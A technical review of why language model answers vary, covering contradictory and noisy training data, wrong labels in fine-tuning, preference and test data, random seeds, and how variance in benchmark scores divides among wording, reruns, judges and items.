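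A contrastive penalty encourages similar hidden states for different wordings of one example and dissimilar ones for different examples, which makes it a useful test of Liu and Chu's explanation. When Sadrieh applied the penalty at the end of the prompt in the two small models, the hidden states for wordings of the same example moved much closer together relative to those for other examples, but the answers became neither more consistent nor more accurate. Making the hidden states of paraphrases more similar was not enough to improve the answers, at least with this measure of closeness.

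After this training, the gap between a model's best and worst templates was still 34 to 57 percent of its average score. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted overlapping words. The gap narrowed when Sadrieh instead had the models rank a fixed set of possible answers, but that test can also hide differences in what a model would write.

Training a model to ignore wording also requires someone to decide which wordings are equivalent. Sadrieh checked the templates by hand and removed those that changed the task. If a training set paired "Explain photosynthesis" with "How do plants eat?" and gave both the same answer, the model would learn to ignore a useful clue about its reader.

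## Noise in the training data

Ng and colleagues name noisy training data as one of three causes of inconsistent answers. A trained model's weights stay fixed, but contradictory training documents can leave its probability split between answers, as with the two dates for one battle. The answer can then vary between runs, prompt wordings or retrained versions of the model.

Suppose the two dates are 1314 and 1315. Sampling exposes the split between them as occasion noise, or disagreement between runs. At a temperature of 1, two runs will disagree half the time if the split is even and 18 percent of the time if it is 90–10.

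Conflicting dates in the training data can also make a model's answer depend on how the question is worded. Documents with the earlier date might mostly say that the battle "was fought", while those with the later date mostly say that the armies "met". A model could then consistently answer 1314 when asked when the battle was fought and 1315 when asked when the armies met.

If the developer trained the model again from a different random starting point, or with the documents in a different order, the new model might consistently give the other date. Each model would be consistent in its own answers, but the two would disagree.

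Contradictory data do not necessarily make a model's output vary. If nine in ten documents have the wrong date, the model may be biased towards that date and give it on every run, for every prompt wording and after every retraining.

### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested what a model learns from contradictory data. The main data set had 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, while in another a single false rule produced the error in every problem of the same type. Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 million to 86 million weights from scratch on each version.

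Researchers usually test models trained on noisy data by comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution and counting how often the correct one is more probable. This overstates how strongly a model favors correct solutions when errors can take many forms. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct and that the other half contain one of 12 equally likely errors. It assigns the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and each wrong one about 4 percent. The correct solution is 12 times as probable as any one wrong solution, so it wins every comparison, but the model would still write a wrong solution half the time.

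Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with every wrong one that the error-generating program could produce:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible errors)

A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would score 50 percent, no matter how many different errors were possible. The table shows how much the 86-million-weight model's results depend on the measure used after training on data with random errors. Each problem had an average of 12 possible errors.

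| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the correct solution beats the one error in the data | 87.4% |
| Share of the correct solution against that one error | 77.6% |
| Share of the correct solution against all possible errors | 59.0% |

A control experiment with the smallest model confirmed the problem. When Krestnikov replaced one false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, the correct solution's success rate in pairs rose from 47 to 79 percent, but its share stayed at 48 percent. An earlier version of the paper used this increase as its main evidence that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, a claim Krestnikov has withdrawn.

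The 59.0 percent score reflects a real but modest preference for correct solutions over random errors. Smaller models scored below 50 percent, partly because they assigned probability to solutions that never appeared in the data, so their scores are not evidence of a preference for errors.

With the single false rule, models of every size preferred the correct solution between 43.5 and 48.8 percent of the time. The false solutions were slightly shorter, which makes a text more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7 to 49.3 percent, which is almost no preference. Models preferred the correct solution 55.6 percent of the time when a different kind of false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

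Models with 418 million to 3 billion weights showed the same contrast. The correct solution's share was 54 to 57 percent against random errors and about 50 percent against a single rule. It fell to 43 to 45 percent when one digit of the problem determined the error, a pattern the models could learn. The lower share may reflect less confidence in the correct solution rather than a shift towards the false system, because the models still gave the correct solution a higher probability than the error the pattern selected.

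These probabilities affect consistency. If a model gave the correct solution a probability of 59 percent on every problem and divided the rest evenly among 12 errors, two samples at a temperature of 1 would agree 36 percent of the time. If it instead split the probability evenly between the correct solution and the answer from one false rule, they would agree 50 percent of the time. At a temperature of zero, the first model would be more consistent, because the correct solution is much more probable than any single error. In the second model, the two answers are almost equally probable, so a rounding difference or a stray space can change which one it outputs.

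Krestnikov did not rerun or reword the problems, so this is only a prediction. The shares are also averages over many problems, so a model that was certain of every answer and correct on 59 percent of the problems would have the same average, though its answers would never vary. When the models wrote out their own solutions at a temperature of zero, 52.8 percent were correct after training with random errors and 35.5 percent after training with the false rule. These results fit the prediction, but they measure accuracy rather than consistency.

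The near-tie became a consistent error as the share of false solutions grew. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favoured the false solution in 72 percent of pairs, and this rose to 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent followed it. Random errors misled the model less. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied frequencies would give the correct one 20 percent, but the 86-million-weight model gave it 36.1 percent. For a developer cleaning a data set, a mistake that many documents share is therefore more dangerous than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

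### Two facts about one person

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for contradictory facts inside models. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as the university they attended. The researchers further trained four existing models, with 1 billion to 4 billion weights, on this material. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on a version without the second biographies.

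They then asked each model for the disputed fact at a temperature of zero. The models gave the second biography's answer for 486 to 503 of the 1,000 people, close to the 500 expected by chance.

To see where the conflict arose, the researchers estimated what GPT-2 XL would have predicted at each layer and calculated the entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 bit when it is evenly split between two answers. It fell similarly in both copies of the model until layer 40 of 47, then continued towards 0 in the copy trained on consistent biographies and rose towards 1 in the copy trained on conflicting ones. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

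The model still contained the fact it left out of its answer. Pham and colleagues identified the 30 attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) that contributed most to the unused fact, and multiplied their output by five. This switched the answer to that fact for 84 to 99 percent of the invented people. In a second data set, about real people and events, the same change switched the answer in 48 to 78 percent of cases, perhaps because the models already knew things about the subjects from their original training.

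Pham and colleagues suggest that separate parts of the network retrieve each of two contradictory facts and that the prompt determines which signal is stronger. If so, contradictory training data would be a cause of sensitivity to wording. Their experiments show that the model retains both facts after training and that an outside intervention can switch between them. An ordinary rewording could plausibly do the same, but they did not test this. They drew one question template at random for each person and did not report how often a different template changed the answer.

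How often each fact appears also matters. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained models on 4,000 sentences, always 40 about each person, but varied how often those sentences linked a person to particular facts. In all nine training runs, a greater imbalance produced a stronger preference for the more frequent pairing. The effect was about ten times as strong in a Ministral model as in a Llama model, so the same imbalance might produce a firm answer in one model and a near-tie between answers in another.

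*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) measured how consistently models answered questions about paraphrases of the same sentence, using some sentences from the training data and some newer ones. The answers were no more consistent for sentences that the models had seen in training. In all but one model, the probabilities assigned to the answer options had an average correlation of less than 0.2 between paraphrases. However, the study did not compare clean sentences with contradictory ones.

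### Facts that rarely appear

A model can split its probability among several answers even when every document in its training data is correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines hallucinations, which are false but plausible answers. In one of its examples, an open-source model was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist, and gave three different wrong dates. Three popular models also failed to give the title or year of Kalai's dissertation.

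The mathematics behind this goes back to a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which *Innovation* (2026) restates. It applies to calibrated models, for which, for example, statements given a 70 percent probability are true 70 percent of the time. Under some assumptions about how facts are distributed, such a model must hallucinate at a rate close to the "missing mass", the probability that the next fact drawn from the same source as the training data is not in that data.

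Statisticians have long estimated what share of facts is missing from a data set by counting the facts that appear in it exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 recorded facts appear only once, the next fact has about a 20 percent chance of being new. Birthdays of little-known people are typical one-off facts, and a model can't work them out from the rest of the data.

The theorem limits how often a model can be right, but not how often it repeats an answer. A calibrated model with no information about a person's birthday would spread its probability over the whole year, so two random draws would match about once in 365 attempts. At a temperature of zero, the same model would give the same date every time, and that date would almost certainly be wrong. Removing errors from the training data would not help, because the data contain too little information about the birthday.

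### Random text

Much of the noise in web data is meaningless rather than false, such as pages that a program has decoded incorrectly. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), Ru, Xie and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on web text in which 0, 1, 5 or 20 percent of the tokens were random. They then measured the loss on clean text. Loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual next token. With 5 percent random tokens the loss rose by 0.2 percent, and with 20 percent it rose by about 1 percent. Training remained stable in every case.

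Their explanation assumes that clean text never begins like gibberish. A model can then learn both with little interference, because an ordinary prompt does not lead it to produce gibberish. They extend this argument to multilingual models, in which text in one language can act as noise for another. A false date, however, follows the same words as the true one, so the two compete for probability. A small number of contradictions could therefore do more harm than a large amount of nonsense.

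The effects on accuracy were also small. When Ru and colleagues used the models' internal representations to classify text, average accuracy on four tests was between 71.1 and 71.3 percent at every level of random noise. Models trained with random tokens from a narrow part of the vocabulary averaged 69.8 percent, although they had a lower loss on clean text than models trained with the usual kind of random noise. Loss is therefore an unreliable guide to accuracy. The study did not check whether models gave the same answers when prompts were rerun or reworded.

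### Different seeds, different models

Two models trained on the same documents can still disagree. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, on a 300-billion-token collection of English text. Each size had ten versions, including one trained earlier. The versions differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the way the software shuffled and packed the documents.

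Models of the same size had similar accuracy, except for two of the ten largest models, which had both shown sudden jumps in loss during training. Yet the models often chose different answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 for identical answers, was about 0.5 between versions. On questions with four options, where chance agreement is about 25 percent, this means that two models choose the same option on about 62 percent of questions.

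These models were about equally good but got different questions right, much as models did under different wordings in the prompt studies. In noise-audit terms, they had little level noise and a lot of pattern noise. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then declined as accuracy improved. Models at that early stage rely heavily on which words are common, and this is the same for every seed.

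These were small models, and they did no better than chance on several of the harder tests. The more accurate models are, the less their answers can differ, as with GPT-5's answers on the law test. The seed also controlled two things, so the results cannot show how much of the disagreement came from the order of the data.

Comparing versions of a model trained with different seeds cannot show that noise in the data contributed to their differences, because every version learned from the same collection, with the same errors and contradictions. Contradictions could make two answers almost equally likely, so that the seed determines which one a version gives, but testing this would require training on a cleaner collection with another set of seeds.

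Someone who uses a single model never sees this variation directly. It appears when a developer replaces the model with a retrained version that has the same average accuracy. Some answers that were right will become wrong, and others will improve.

### Wrong labels in fine-tuning

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares wrong labels with typing and grammatical errors. The researchers fine-tuned three models to classify reviews as positive or negative, to find answers in a passage and to translate English into French. They corrupted the training data at rates of 20, 30 and 40 percent. A wrong label is an incorrect target output, such as a reversed verdict on a review, a random answer to a question or an unrelated translation. The table shows results at 40 percent, with accuracy for reviews and an overlap score out of 100 for questions.

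| Task | Model | Clean data | Wrong labels | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| Reviews | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Reviews | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Questions | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Questions | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 |

Wrong labels did far more harm than typing or grammatical errors, which had little effect. Scores were sometimes higher with typing errors. Wrong labels harmed translation less in the two larger models. Qwen2's score, for example, fell from 44.8 to 42.7.

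A given rate of wrong labels damages the data more than the same rate of typing errors, because a reversed label trains the model on the opposite of what the review says, while typing errors in about a tenth of the words usually leave the review readable. Some of the results are erratic. Llama-2's score on questions was 52.2 with 30 percent wrong labels and 73.9 with 40 percent, and its score on reviews was higher with 30 percent wrong labels than with none. Chance differences between training runs may explain this, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the individual figures.

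Wrong labels can also affect consistency in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose 40 percent of the labels on clearly positive reviews are wrong, and a model learns to give "positive" a probability of 60 percent. At a temperature of zero it labels all such reviews correctly, but at a temperature of 1, two runs on the same review agree only 52 percent of the time. Conversely, a model that memorises its wrong labels may repeat the same mistakes on every run, with low accuracy but no variation. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model contradict itself, but this study recorded only the quality of the models' outputs and changes in their internal states.

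### Mistakes and disagreements in preference data

In preference training, developers often use records of which answers people preferred to train a reward model, which scores each answer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many preference labels are wrong in five public data sets.

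| Data set | Who judged the answers | Samples flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and a language model | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 38.97% |
| SHP | people | 47.77% |

Taken literally, the last two figures are alarming. If half of the labels in a two-label data set were wrong at random, the data set would contain no information, and SHP would be close to that point.

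Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a statistical model's prediction and flags labels that conflict with it. A flagged label is not a confirmed error. The person who labeled the example may have made a mistake, but the prediction may also be wrong, or the answer may have been hard to judge.

The form of the data may also have inflated the two highest figures. HH-RLHF records which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, and SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. The other three contain ratings of individual answers. The 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF are twice the number of comparisons in its training set, so the audit seems to have labelled the two answers in each pair separately. A good answer that lost to a slightly better one would carry a negative label, and a program that saw the answer alone could reasonably flag that label as wrong.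 This could explain why HelpSteer, which also comes from human judges, has a tenth of the flagged samples.

Even perfect software could not tell mistakes from disagreement using the labels alone. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two examples. In the first, a user asks to move an appointment to 10 a.m. and one of the two answers says 2 p.m., so anyone who prefers that answer has made a mistake. In the second, one answer offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. Both are reasonable, and people differ over which is better.

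The paper gives an equation for how true preferences turn into recorded ones. Let μ be the chance that a good answer receives a bad label and ν the chance that a bad answer receives a good one. Then

P(good label) = (1 − μ − ν) × P(truly good) + ν

Suppose 70 percent of people label an answer good. The answer may be good by everyone's standards, and the other 30 percent labeled it bad by mistake (μ = 0.3, ν = 0). Or nobody may have made a mistake, and 70 percent sincerely like it (μ = 0, ν = 0). Both cases produce the same 70 percent, so collecting more labels of the same kind would measure that figure more precisely without distinguishing between them.

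*CleanRM* proposes to handle noisy labels with a small set of clean ones from experts or repeated annotation. This works for the appointment example, but an expert labeling the choice between help and sympathy would be setting a standard rather than discovering one.

Asking the same people again would be more informative. If most of the 30 percent who gave a bad label change their minds, their first labels were probably slips. If they give the same label again, the difference between people is stable. Whether a stable difference counts as noise depends on the purpose of the data, as it did when Kishore decided which prompts were equally acceptable. A company that has told its staff to put practical help first can treat a vote for sympathy as an error, but a developer whose product will serve the general public loses information by deleting that vote.

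Neither paper on reward models measured whether wrong preference labels make a language model less consistent. Wrong labels might instead cause bias. For instance, a reward model that learned to overvalue long answers would push every answer toward greater length.

### Wrong labels in tests

Wrong test labels affect only a model's score, but they can make a consistent model look wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, a 2021 machine learning conference paper, noted that researchers had studied these errors less than errors in training labels, and that they could destabilise comparisons between models.

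Kejriwal and colleagues applied noise-audit methods to this problem. In the laboratory part of the study, six people labelled 2,379 items about everyday situations such as camping and visits to the dentist. On a scale from 0 to 1, level noise ranged from 0.02 to 0.16, and pattern noise, calculated with the researchers' revised formula, ranged from 0.22 to 0.23. The labellers were about equally inclined to accept a statement but disagreed about which ones. True-or-false questions produced less level noise than four-point ratings for three of the four topics.

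For the online part, 244 crowd workers judged whether sentences such as "He drinks milk" were plausible, and each of the 2,000 sentences received five labels. Removing workers who had labelled only a few sentences reduced level noise but left pattern noise about the same. The disagreements therefore seem to have come largely from the sentences themselves, not from a few careless workers.

Kejriwal and colleagues then took 100 sentences from each level of agreement and scored ChatGPT's judgments against both the workers' majority and the answer key published with the test.

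| Workers' votes | Sentences in the test | ChatGPT's accuracy by majority vote | ChatGPT's accuracy by published key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1,249 | 95% | 95% |
| 4–1 | 497 | 90% | 86% |
| 3–2 | 254 | 70% | 76% |

Scoring ChatGPT against the majority vote instead of the published key changed its score by 4 points in one group and 6 in another, in opposite directions. If the samples represent their groups, these changes almost cancel out over the whole test, where ChatGPT would score 90.6 percent by majority vote and 90.4 percent by the published key.

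The low scores in the last row do not prove that ChatGPT had poor judgment. If 60 percent of all people find a sentence plausible, a majority of five randomly chosen people would still call it implausible 32 percent of the time. A model that always gave the more popular answer would therefore score only 68 percent on such sentences.

Other tests have similar faults. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) collected 5,000 judgments on 250 questions. For more than 20 percent of them, the option people found most plausible was not the official answer. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues found duplicate questions, ambiguous wording and implausible answers in three tests of social reasoning.

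Language models had low accuracy and highly variable results on the disputed questions in the 2024 study. Ambiguity in the questions explains the unstable answers better than bad labels do. An ambiguous question can make the people who write the answer key disagree and also make a model split its probability between two options. Researchers who want to measure noise in a model should therefore report results separately for questions on which people agree.

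### Consistency and accuracy

To test whether noisy training data cause models to be inconsistent, researchers would have to change the amount of noise in the data and then measure whether the model's answers agree with one another. Most of these studies did only one of the two.

| Study | What differed in training | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Krestnikov | random errors or a false rule | probability of the correct solution, accuracy |
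| Pham and colleagues | conflicting or consistent biographies | spread of probability, effect of interventions |
| *When the Wrong Key Wins* | frequency of each fact | preference between two candidates |
| Ru and colleagues | amount of random text | loss, accuracy |
| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | wrong labels, typing and grammatical errors | accuracy and other quality scores, internal changes |
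| van der Wal and colleagues | seed only | accuracy, agreement between models |
| *Causal Understanding by LLMs* | whether a sentence was in the data | agreement between paraphrases |

The last two studies measured consistency, but neither changed the amount of noise. The best evidence that noise causes inconsistency comes from Pham and colleagues, whose models differed only in whether the biographies conflicted. Conflicting biographies made the model spread its probability more widely, and random sampling from such a spread produces different answers. This supports the causal claim for sampled answers about facts with two competing versions, in models of up to 4 billion weights.

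The evidence that conflicting training data makes answers change with the wording is still indirect, but a direct test would take little extra work. Pham and colleagues already have matching models with and without the conflict, and a list of question templates. They would only need to ask both models about every person with every template and compare how often their answers change.

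## Dividing the variation among its sources

Estimates of how much of the variation in test results is due to prompt wording range from under 0.5 percent to about half. The highest comes from Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, and the lowest from a safety test by Messing. The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they are shares of different totals.

### Crossed experiments

In a crossed experiment, researchers ask every question in every wording and repeat each combination several times. Suppose a model answers two questions in two wordings, with ten runs of each combination. The table gives the share of correct answers.

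| | Wording A | Wording B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Question 2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the 40 answers have an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The law of total variance divides this into the average variance within the four cells and the variance of the cells' averages. A cell with a share *p* of correct answers has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which averages 0.10 over the four cells. Only the run changes within a cell, so this part comes from reruns. The other 0.14 has three components:

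- The questions' averages lie 0.3 above and below the overall average, which contributes 0.3² = 0.09.
- The wordings' averages lie 0.2 above and below it, which contributes 0.2² = 0.04. This is the main effect of wording.
- If the two effects simply added up, question 1 in wording A would score 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1. It actually scores 1.0, and the other three cells also miss their sums by 0.1. This is the interaction, and it contributes 0.1² = 0.01.

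Wording accounts for 17 percent of the variance through its main effect and 4 percent through the interaction, while reruns account for 42 percent.

The textbook chapter *Reliability*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, derives the same kind of formula for models and questions and explains why repeated runs are necessary. With one run per combination, each cell would contain a single 0 or 1. If the model failed question 2 in wording B, nobody could tell whether that wording works badly for that question or the model failed by chance. One figure would include both the interaction between question and wording and the rerun noise.

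Even repeated runs can wrongly suggest that a model's output doesn't vary. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked LLM judges to score the same answers three times and at first got identical responses for 99.8 percent of the repeats, because the service relaying the requests had stored the first response and was resending it. Anand noticed only because each response carried an identifier.

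Testing more models adds more variance components. Kishore breaks down the variance in artificial ratings of language learners' writing, with four wordings, three models and five runs. Real differences between responses account for 67.5 percent of the variance. Disagreement between models about which responses are better is the largest source of error, at 9.5 percent. Reruns contribute 6.7 percent, and wording contributes 3.3 percent as a main effect and 3.2 percent through its interaction with the responses. Someone who only reran one prompt on one model would find agreement of about .93. The generalizability coefficient for a single rating is .74, because it also counts differences between acceptable prompts and models as error. Averaging five runs raises it to .78, and averaging one run from each of three models raises it to .87.

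### Questions and reruns

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses a simpler, two-part division. Prediction noise is variation between a model's answers to the same question. Data noise comes from testing the model on one set of questions instead of another, equally good set. Their variances add up to the total variance.

Data noise remains even if a model always gives the same answer to the same question. In one of Wang's examples, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. If A could answer half of all such questions, its score would still vary between sets of 100 with a standard deviation of 5 questions. B's two-question lead is therefore no evidence that it is better.

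Lowering the temperature does not necessarily make a score more certain, because for answers marked right or wrong, the total variance depends only on accuracy. At 60 percent accuracy, the variance is 0.24, whether the model always solves the same 60 percent of the questions or has a 60 percent chance of solving each one. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, most of the variance came from prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and from data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

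Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the noise. If *A* and *B* are their results on a question, then

variance of (*A* − *B*) = variance of *A* + variance of *B* − 2 × covariance of *A* and *B*

The covariance is positive when the same questions are hard for both models. A paired comparison then cancels much of the effect of difficulty by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question.

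Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. A model with 50 percent accuracy has a standard error of √(0.25/164), or about 4 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the value that unlimited data would give. The standard error of the difference between two such models is √2 times as large, and the difference must be at least about twice its standard error to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

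| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing removes the variation in question difficulty that the models share, and averaging reduces the random variation between runs. Either method alone leaves the other source of noise in place, which is why combining them helps so much.

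Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, prediction noise in the paired comparisons was usually greater than data noise. The gap was especially large for two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Prediction noise produced a standard error about six times as large as data noise did, so averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error by about three quarters. All the tests had right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for essays or advice.

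### Prompts and models

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave each of 12 models the same ten prompts, 100 times per prompt. Every prompt asked for uses for a plastic bottle, a standard kind of creativity test. Software scored the ideas for originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each response.

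| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Reruns | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Most of the 36 percent came from prompts that asked for more than the basic request, such as one that told the model it was the most creative person on the planet and another that told it to avoid generic ideas. Under Kishore's rule, these are different instruments, so the 36 percent doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. Four of the ten prompts made minor changes to the basic request: a rephrasing, a formatting rule, a different order and some typing errors. Their originality scores were about the same as the basic request's. None of the prompts asked for a particular number of ideas, which helps explain why the choice of prompt made so little difference to the count.

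The interaction changed some models' rankings considerably. Grok 4.1 came first for originality with the "most creative person" prompt but fell as low as 11th with others, while Gemini 3 Pro came first or second with every prompt.

The paper gives a narrow 95 percent interval, 35.8 to 37.1 percent, for the prompts' share of the variance in originality. This interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, because the researchers calculated it by resampling the runs within each combination of model and prompt. If prompt effects follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval for a variance estimated from ten prompts runs from about half the estimate to more than three times the estimate. Another team using ten different prompts could easily get a very different share.

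In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) compare noise with the differences between models that researchers want to detect. They gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values, such as how important God is in the respondent's life. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across ten random seeds to the standard deviation across 30 system prompts, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. In 49 of 117 valid cases (42 percent), the result exceeded 1.

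In those cases, one answer is a poor guide to how a model differs from the others. But the method tends to overstate the noise, because the variances of independent sources add, so two standard deviations of 0.6 combine to 0.85, not 1.2. Some system prompts were also deliberately friendly or combative, and a change of tone may reasonably affect an answer about values. However, the total for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be too low, because the researchers could not vary its seed and so its rerun noise was zero.

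### Judges, wordings and benchmark averages

Messing divides a different quantity, the variance of a benchmark's average score. One test used AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. Three LLM judges decided whether 141 responses from four models were safe, using several wordings of the judging prompt.

| Source | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Judges' overall severity (level noise) | 43.8% |
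| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Interaction of judge and response (pattern noise) | 16.7% |
| Interaction of judge and wording | 12.4% |
| Main effect of wording | under 0.5% |

About 94 percent of the verdicts were "safe", and most of the disagreement concerned a few borderline responses.

Wording may have mattered even though its main effect was small. A wording that made one judge stricter and another more lenient could leave the average unchanged and still contribute to the 12.4 percent. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) bases its claim that prompts matter little in its own data on the full breakdown, including the interaction between prompt and model, rather than on the main effect alone.

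The MMLU test had an answer key, so it needed no judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance of the average, the interaction between question and model for 10.5 percent, differences between models for 6.7 percent, and all the prompt terms together for 2.7 percent. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four prompt wordings.

These figures describe an average over 200 questions, three models and all four wordings. Averaging over the wordings divides each prompt term by four. If Messing had used only one wording, the prompts' share would be roughly 10 percent by the same estimates.

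### Why wording's share can be small or large

The same set of answers can give very different shares for wording. Suppose a model's results have the following sources of variance, and reruns always agree:

- 0.15 from differences between items
- 0.05 from the interaction of item and wording
- 0.0001 from the main effect of wording

The main effect has a standard deviation of √0.0001 = 0.01, so a typical wording raises or lowers overall accuracy by about 1 percentage point. If researchers test *N* items in one wording, the variance of the average is

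0.15/*N* + 0.05/*N* + 0.0001

Averaging over items shrinks the first term because easy items offset hard ones, and the second because a wording that helps with one item hurts with another. It does not shrink the third, because the wording shifts all the items in the same direction.

| Source | Single answer | Average of 500 items | Average of 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.15 (75%) | 0.0003 (60%) | 0.000015 (12.5%) |
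| Item and wording | 0.05 (25%) | 0.0001 (20%) | 0.000005 (4%) |
| Wording alone | 0.0001 (0.05%) | 0.0001 (20%) | 0.0001 (83%) |
| Total | 0.2001 | 0.0005 | 0.00012 |

Wording accounts for 25 percent of the variance of a single answer, almost all of it through its interaction with the item. The main effect of wording accounts for only 0.05 percent of that variance. Its share rises to 20 percent for a 500-item average and 83 percent for a 10,000-item average, although the model is equally sensitive to wording in all three columns.

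Romanou and colleagues' "up to half" is a share of the variance of single answers, as in the first column. It combines the main effect with the interaction and any rerun noise. Messing's figures are shares of the variance of an average, and the "under 0.5 percent" covers only the main effect.

The different totals explain only part of the gap. Brittlebench's changes include heavy typing errors, which are much harsher than a polite rewording. Messing excluded any wording that changed the answer format. The safety test measured how wording affects judges, not the models that answered the questions.

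The interaction matters most to someone who asks a question once, because the relevant total is the variance of a single answer. When someone compares two models' scores on a large benchmark, the main effect can matter more, and so can any tendency of one wording to favour one of the models.

### Error bars that ignore the wording

The usual error bar for a benchmark score comes from the standard deviation of the results divided by √*N*. When only one wording is used, its main effect is the same for every item and adds nothing to the standard deviation, so the error bar leaves it out. The next table applies the formula to the invented model. The table's full margin also includes the main effect, and its last column shows how often the usual interval would contain the model's average over all acceptable wordings.

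| Items | Usual 95% margin (points) | Full 95% margin (points) | Usual interval contains the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±3.9 | ±4.4 | 92% |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 | ±2.1 | 58% |
| 100,000 | ±0.3 | ±2.0 | 22% |

Adding test questions narrows the usual interval around the model's score for one wording, which may differ from its average over all wordings. In Wang's appendix, the general condition for this kind of averaging is that chance must affect each question independently. The random draws behind separate answers meet this condition, but a training seed or a prompt template used for a whole test does not, because it affects every answer. Drawing a new wording at random for each question would come closer to meeting the condition.

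Messing found the same problem in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Three LLM judges scored 4,676 of these contests using five prompt wordings. Confidence intervals from one judge and one wording were reasonably reliable with 100 contests, but with 2,000, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78 percent of the time.

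Some published intervals leave out even more sources of variation. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 computing tasks, gives intervals that cover only reruns of those tasks. For 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, the intervals do not overlap. Messing recalculated the intervals to include the choice of tasks and of harness, the software that supplies an agent's instructions and tools. The intervals then overlapped for all 16 pairs. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, describes the limits of its intervals more openly. It calculates them by resampling its short scenarios and states that variation between prompts is outside its scope.

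Whether a score's uncertainty interval should include a source of variation depends on what the score is for. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Only an estimate of the latter needs to allow for the choice of questions. Similarly, a company that will always use one prompt template can leave out the main effect of wording, but a laboratory that publishes a score as a general measure of ability has to include it.

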